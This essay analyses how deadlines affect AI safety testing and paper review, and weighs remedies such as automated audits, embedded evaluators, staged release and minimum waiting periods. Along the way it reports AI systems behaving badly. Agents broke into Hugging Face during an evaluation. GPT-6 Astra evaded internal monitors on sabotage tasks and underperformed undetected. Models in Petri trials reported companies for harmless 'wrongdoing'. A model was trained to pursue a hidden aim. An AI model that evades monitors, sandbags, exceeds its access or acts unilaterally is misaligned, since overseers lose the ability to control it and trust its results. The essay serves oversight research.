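The most convincing remedies let people do slow work before the deadline or ensure that missing it has few consequences. Minimum waiting periods could also help, but only if testers have enough staff to use the time and the wait begins before a company starts using the model internally. No one appears to have run a controlled comparison of any remedy for safety testing, so the evidence is a few cases, testimony and inference from how each remedy works. Some measurements exist for research papers, but they are mostly counts of submissions or uploaded code rather than errors.

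### Softer deadlines and better checks for papers

Authors can submit to TMLR at any time, so spending two more weeks checking a paper delays it by only two weeks. Missing a conference deadline to do the same checking can mean waiting months for the next one. In Austin's model, rolling submission lowers *C*, the penalty for admitting that work isn't ready. TMLR also asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested, not whether the result is important. So an author who reruns an experiment and gets a less impressive number has less to lose by reporting it.

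ACL Rolling Review, which began in 2021, serves the main conferences on natural language processing. Authors submit to a shared pool in one of several cycles a year, receive reviews, and then offer the reviewed paper to a conference. They can revise a poorly reviewed paper and resubmit it with the earlier reviews attached. Bengio worried that authors were sending rejected papers to new reviewers without fixing them, and this system removes some of the incentive to do so. But each cycle still has a deadline, and authors who want a particular conference have to submit by the last cycle that feeds into it.

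Neither TMLR nor ACL Rolling Review has clearly reduced errors. TMLR's papers contain about as many mistakes as conference papers, and Sakai and colleagues found fabricated citations at language conferences that used ACL Rolling Review for their main papers. These comparisons are not fair tests, because authors choose where to submit and AI writing tools spread over the same period. Still, they make it unlikely that changing the submission calendar alone would be enough.

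Grant applications provide better evidence that deadlines themselves produce hurried submissions. When the US National Science Foundation dropped deadlines for four geoscience programmes, the number of proposals fell by 59%, according to *No pressure* (Hand, 2016), a report in the journal Science. A similar fall in machine learning submissions would leave reviewers with far more time for each paper. But the figure doesn't measure the quality of the proposals, and some applicants may only have postponed applying. Machine learning researchers also fear that a rival will publish first, so they would still hurry without a deadline.

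Checklists remind tired authors of steps they might forget. NeurIPS introduced one on reproducibility in 2019. Pineau and colleagues (2021) reported in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that the share of accepted papers with code rose from about half to nearly three quarters in a year. At the same time, the conference began encouraging authors to share code, so the checklist may not have caused the increase. Authors can also tick every box minutes before the deadline without checking their work.

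In 2024, NeurIPS let authors use a language model to review their checklist answers before submitting. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg et al., 2024) reports that more than 70% of survey respondents found the tool useful, but also that invented justifications could improve the model's assessment. Such a tool is therefore better at helping honest authors catch omissions than at restraining careless ones.

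Authors could also run Bianchi and colleagues' cheap checker before submitting. It would typically report about four real mistakes and one false alarm for the author to dismiss. This suits a rushed final day because it takes little of the author's time. However, it cannot run missing experiments, and authors who rely on it may read their own papers less carefully.

Conferences can limit submissions per author so that each person writes fewer papers. CVPR, a computer vision conference, set a limit of 25 in 2025, which affects very few people because it is several times what the average AI author publishes in a year. A much lower limit would mainly affect supervisors who put their names on many students' papers, and a group could evade it by leaving a name off or submitting elsewhere. Even authors who wrote fewer papers might not spend the time saved on checking, so the benefit is speculative.

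### Doing more in the same time

Automation is the most obvious way for safety testers to make better use of limited time. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool that lets anyone run automated audits with an investigator model and a judge model. A tester only has to describe a situation in a few sentences, so trying an idea takes minutes instead of the hours it takes to build a test by hand.

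UK AISI had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week and used an early version of Petri to build its tests. The tool probably let the institute try more situations than it could have otherwise, but nobody repeated the work without Petri to check.

Automated audits can find behaviour that few people would think to test. In Anthropic's trials of Petri, some models tried to report companies for "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the sea. A person still has to decide what such a result means. The model may give too much weight to rules, or it may be reacting to a story that sounds like a scandal, and these problems would need different fixes.

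Teams can better estimate how much an automated audit misses by testing it on a model with a planted fault. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and then had AI agents investigate it. A single agent identified the aim in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised this to 42%. Today's models are far more capable, so these figures are probably too low for current audits. Still, the experiment shows that parallel runs can find some of what one run misses, and a team can repeat it with little effort before trusting a new auditor.

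Better models do not yet remove the need for human researchers. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (2026) graded six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

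Epoch AI did not test auditing, but like a person in a hurry, an auditor with these habits might try familiar tricks, accept its first explanation for a strange result and leave the most important transcript out of its summary. If it favored its own output, it might also be too lenient towards a model similar to itself. Automation would then produce more tests without making them much more inventive.

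Using several judge models helps only if they make different mistakes. If three judges each miss 10% of bad transcripts independently, only 0.1% will get past all three, but if they tend to fail on the same kinds of transcript, they may all miss the same 10%. Judges from different developers are less likely to have the same weaknesses, though they are often trained on similar data. Independence also matters when a model helps to repair its own tests, as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

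A sensible division of labour is to let models run many situations while people invent new ones and read the strangest transcripts. But managers may treat automation as a reason to shorten the testing window. OpenAI cited more efficient, automated testing when it answered complaints about short windows in 2025. If a tool doubles the number of sessions per day and the company halves the number of days, testers run as many sessions as before but have half as long to think about them.

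### Starting before the model is finished

Testers can build tools, agree on what would count as a worrying result and fix their evaluation harness before the final model exists. Suppose they have ten working days, can run 250 sessions a day and usually spend the first six days building and debugging. That leaves time for 1,000 sessions. If they rehearse on an earlier checkpoint and need only one day for repairs, they can run 2,250. If they then see no misbehaviour, they can rule out a rate above about 0.13% of sessions with 95% confidence, instead of 0.3%.

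Rehearsing tests on earlier versions of a model is worthwhile if testers have spare time before the evaluation window opens and almost none afterwards. Earlier versions are imperfect substitutes for the new model, and some of the rehearsed tests may turn out to be irrelevant. The preparation mainly helps with harnesses, known problems and routine analysis. If the new model does something unexpected, testers still have to work out what to do within the window.

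UK AISI recommends testing a model throughout its life, when there is reason to expect a meaningful rise in risk. One trigger is a model beating the previous best results on general benchmarks, even during training. Others include a released model gaining new tools, becoming able to handle longer documents, or becoming more useful because of an outside discovery. Testing at these points spreads the work out and catches some problems that a single test before release would miss. It also requires more tests, which could overstretch a small team.

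Finding a problem during training leaves more ways to correct it than finding it later. Anthropic describes a plan in which researchers look for warning signs, roughly identify the cause, and rewind the later stages of training as far as needed to try again. They repeat this until the model seems well aligned, or change plans if they keep failing in the same way. They also keep monitoring the model after release.

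Repeatedly rewinding and retesting a model can make a pass less reliable. Suppose a flaw in the training data makes every version of the model harmful, and the test misses the harm 10% of the time. If researchers rewind ten times and each result is independent, the chance that at least one harmful version passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Researchers can reduce this risk by correcting the cause before each new attempt and saving some tests for the end. A company should also disclose how many versions failed, because a pass on the tenth attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

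### Testing before internal use

OpenAI reports that staff could not use GPT-6 Astra widely as a coding agent until it had passed alignment evaluations and completed a period of restricted use. The company tightened its controls after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Software monitored all of Astra's tool use and could alert people to stop it. OpenAI paused any work that did not meet the new safeguards until it complied.

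A blocking test gives testers some power over the schedule because it holds up the people waiting to use the model, but it also exposes testers to pressure from those people. Anthropic's 24-hour blocking test of Claude Mythos Preview missed the model's worst behaviour. A period of restricted use may therefore matter as much as the test, because it lets staff see how the model handles real work while limiting the damage it can do.

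Restricted use depends on good monitoring, but OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers told it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. It could also deliberately underperform in tests without detection. OpenAI saw these results mainly when it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and in its other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Six days after the launch, the company added a caution that finding no failures in its alignment evaluations did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

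A test before internal use could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the agents carried it out during an evaluation. Preventing that kind of harm requires secure test environments as well as early tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final checkpoint would also have come too late. It recommends embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a company with roughly an employee's access.

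Embedded evaluators could save time at each release because they would already know the company's tools and monitoring systems. They could investigate a problem when it first appeared in training. They could also check things that testing the model cannot reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every internal use and how staff respond to an alarm. Apollo Research acknowledges that developers know their own training runs far better than outsiders can. But it argues that outside specialists can pool their expertise in detecting scheming (a model secretly working against its developer) and apply it at several companies.

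METR designed the assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to be repeated periodically, without tying it to releases, so a product launch need not set its deadline. METR assessed whole companies instead of single models, examining whether AI agents inside them had the means, motive and opportunity to run without human knowledge or permission. It used tests, information from the companies and an embedded red-teaming exercise.

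Companies have begun to adopt embedded evaluators. Anthropic has started working with them, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It is too early to know whether they find problems that ordinary external testers would miss. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may also come to share their assumptions, which is a reason to rotate evaluators and have them publish their findings.

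Staffing could be the tightest limit. *The situation we are in* reproduces a statement that METR and other independent groups are badly under-resourced for the pace of AI development. They struggle to build benchmarks quickly enough, respond to developers' safety claims and carry out all the assessments that companies and governments request. Permanent access would not solve this problem and could worsen it by adding work between releases.

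### Acting cautiously when time runs out

A developer can also plan for its tests not finishing in time. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not yet tell whether the model had crossed the threshold for giving serious help to people trying to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had clearly ruled this out for earlier models but could no longer do so, according to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*. It therefore applied the stricter safeguards that the threshold would have required, including software to block dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

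Under this approach, a company applies strict safeguards until tests rule the danger out. An unfinished test then leaves the safeguards in place, whereas it would favour a looser release if the company waited for proof of danger. Managers who want fewer restrictions therefore have a reason to give testers more time. Anthropic could take this approach on launch day only because it had already built the safeguards.

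Strict safeguards may block requests from harmless users. Anthropic accepted more false alarms for the same reason when it launched Claude Fable 5. The method also works better for some dangers than for others. A filter can block instructions for making a weapon, but no simple filter stops an agent from taking a reckless shortcut during an ordinary task. A company that adds strict safeguards late also still needs time to test whether they work.

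Staged release limits the number of people who can use a model while the developer learns more about it. OpenAI used an early form of this in 2019, when it released four sizes of its language model GPT-2 between February and November. More recently, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners, and OpenAI first opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Users try things that testers would not think of, and a developer can withdraw a model from 20 companies more easily than from millions of people. But the selected companies are unlikely to include the attackers developers worry about most, so a preview without incidents is weak evidence about misuse.

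*Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns against delaying only public release. If a company withholds a model from the public but keeps using it to develop the next one, the gap between internal and public models grows. Outsiders then have less chance to notice problems or prepare, and a few people control the most capable AI. When the post appeared, Anthropic had been using Mythos Preview internally for four months, and the public still could not use it. The author would prefer companies to slow development and internal use as well.

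That argument is strongest for the risk that a model works against its developer, because using the model internally may shape the next one. It is weaker for misuse. The author accepts that delaying public release probably reduces misuse in the short term, and is far from confident about the overall balance. A developer worried about both risks could first release a model in settings where mistakes matter little, and only later let it work on its successor.

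In November 2026, Anthropic went further than a staged release and paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A pause gives testers time to finish their work, but pausing only general release doesn't remove the risk from using the models internally.

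### How long should a model have to wait?

Several proposals replace these judgements with a number of days. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, gives a figure. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a fixed wait before internal use. Amodei wants a wait before a much stronger model helps build the next one, and Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment.

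| Proposal | Length | Approximate working days | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | 20 business days, as an example | 20 | no particular use, but evaluators must get adequate time |
| annawang | 10 calendar days at first, perhaps 90 later | 6 to 8 at first | all internal use except safety testing |
| Amodei | 60 to 90 days at first | 43 to 64 | using the model to improve future models |
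| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | 10 | research aimed at improving future models |

Companies that sign the EU code commit to giving evaluators enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, depending on the risk and how new the method is. The code gives the example that "a period of at least 20 business days is appropriate" for most risks and methods. Because this is only an example, a company that allowed eight days would not automatically break its commitment, but it would need a good reason to call eight days adequate. Some tests need more than 20 business days, including any uplift trial like the eight-week one in biology.

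The same commitment covers independent external evaluators, but a company can do without them if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already judged safe, or if the company searches early and finds no qualified evaluator. Signing the code is also optional. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool for complying with the EU's AI Act. AEF-1, a 2025 standard quoted by miclchen, says only that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for substantially new systems.

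Besides time, the code asks for evaluators to have enough computing power to repeat tests, enough staff, and engineers to find bugs that make a model look weaker than it is. These may be its most useful provisions, because twenty days with one shared connection could produce less evidence than ten days with all of them.

Under annawang's proposal, a developer would file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor. A hash is a short code calculated from the model's exact weights, so the developer could not swap in a different version undetected. Nobody could use that checkpoint internally, except for safety testing, until the waiting period ended. The developer could keep training in the meantime. annawang argues that pausing training too would encourage developers to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

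The wait would apply when a model was substantially more capable than the last model that completed its wait. Suppose "substantially" means 10% better on some measure. If the rule compared each version with the one just before it, a developer could improve by 9% at a time and never have to wait. Measured from the last version that waited, two 9% improvements compound to 18.8%, so the rule applies. Developers could still game the measure to some extent, for example by putting little effort into elicitation, so annawang suggests a penalty for models wrongly treated as exempt.

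Tying the wait to exact weights could tempt a developer to leave a minor fault alone. If testers find a fault on day nine of a ten-day wait and engineers retrain the model to fix it, the repaired checkpoint has a new hash and its wait starts again. The new wait allows time for retesting, but it also delays release. The proposal lets an auditor approve early use of a named checkpoint only to respond to a specific emergency. A shorter second wait for small repairs might help, but it would give developers a reason to describe large changes as small.

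Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days is meant instead to stop AI systems from building their successors in a rapid loop without human understanding, and he would let a government agency lengthen it substantially. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes and welcomes the proposal but considers the period too short. Sixty days would provide about 43 working days, enough for two consecutive 20-day evaluations but barely enough for the laboratory phase of the biology trial, even if its team had finished all its preparation beforehand.

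Anthropic's 14-day experiment would give testers about half as much time as the EU's example. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate. The wording quoted there covers only research to improve the capabilities of future models, so staff could apparently still use a new model for other work during the two weeks. The wait alone would therefore not have prevented incidents like those with Mythos Preview.

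### Waiting is not testing

A minimum period before release creates time for testing only if testers have access to the model, computing power and a plan. Even then, a company could let 60 days pass without testing anything. Regulators could require developers to name their tests in advance and report which ones they finished, so that others could see whether they had used the time.

It may be better to require both a set of tests and a minimum number of days before a release. If the wait ended whenever the tests were complete, an option annawang also mentions, testers would have a reason to finish quickly, and a manager could press them to drop a difficult test. A fixed period removes much of that incentive because finishing on day eight would not move a day-ten release any earlier.

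The end of a minimum testing period could become the new deadline. If the minimum is 60 days and managers plan to launch on day 61, a tester who needs until day 70 faces the same pressure as before. FDA deadlines set a maximum review time rather than a minimum, but they show that decisions can cluster heavily around an official date. A rule would reduce this pressure if it treated an unfinished test as a reason to delay the launch, even if the tester hasn't proved that the model is dangerous.

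Delay also makes patients, businesses and people defending computer systems wait longer for useful tools, and a developer that waits alone may fall behind competitors that do not. A legal minimum period for all developers would reduce that disadvantage within a country but not between countries. A fixed period would delay minor updates as long as large advances unless the rule exempted them, and developers could dispute what each exemption covers.

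Forecasts suggest that a waiting period would slow AI development less than critics might fear, though the size of the delay is uncertain. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers can keep using the best model that has finished its wait, which is only slightly behind. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months. This estimate also uses the AI Futures Project's modelling, so the two forecasts are not independent.

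These forecasts estimate how much a wait would slow progress, not how many faults testers would find. A wait could triple the testing time for each model while barely delaying superintelligence, and a rule could slow development considerably without improving any test.

The timing of a delay for testing may matter more than its length. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that tests just before a public release come too late for several dangers. Before release, someone could steal a powerful model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could sabotage research while staff used it. METR asked developers to test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use, and to forecast them before training.

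METR did not want companies to abandon testing before release, which it considered probably necessary to prevent outsiders from misusing a model. A 20-day evaluation that starts after months of internal use can still help prevent that misuse, but not harm that has already happened inside the company. annawang's waiting period would cover most of that gap. However, someone could steal a model's weights during training, before any waiting period begins, so developers have to secure and monitor models from the start of training.
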